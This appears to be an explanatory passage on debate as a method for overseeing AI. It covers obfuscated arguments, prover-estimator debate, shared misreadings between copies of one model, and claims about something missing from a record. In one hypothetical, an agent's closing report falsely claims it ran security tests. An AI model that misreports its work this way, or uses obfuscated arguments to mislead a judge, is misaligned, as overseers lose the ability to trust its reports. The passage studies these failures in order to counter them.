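A long argument can contain a false step that neither debater can locate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats these obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail. Both debaters can detect that the argument contains a false step, but finding it would take far more computation than either has. In one mathematical example, the critic would have to find a factor of a huge number. Because the critic can't point to the false step, the judge may accept the argument.

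*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a reply in which the critic estimates the probability that each step is true instead of having to find the false one. If the critic knows that one of 100 steps is false but not which, it might give each a 99% chance of being true. Its opponent can't tell which step is false either, so it can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. If the steps are treated as independent, an argument that needs all 100 would then have only about a 37% chance of being sound. This result is theoretical, and the safety case sketch calls for a proof that whichever method a developer uses avoids the problem.

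Obfuscated arguments are probably less of a problem when the dispute is about a single fact in a summary, because a passage in the source often settles it. A misreading that both debaters share is harder to deal with. Carro and colleagues used two copies of the same model, and Kenton and colleagues had one model play both parts. Telling one copy to argue against the letter may prompt it to search the lease again, but it won't quote clause 31 if it misunderstands the clause. A different model might quote it if it doesn't misunderstand the clause too.

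Some disputes are about something missing from the record. If a closing report falsely claims that the agent ran the security tests, no single line of the log shows that it didn't. The judge can ask the model defending the report to quote the line where the tests ran, and reject the claim if it can't. But if a book summary leaves out a theme that builds up through small details, the critic may have to quote dozens of passages, and the judge still has to decide whether they form a theme.
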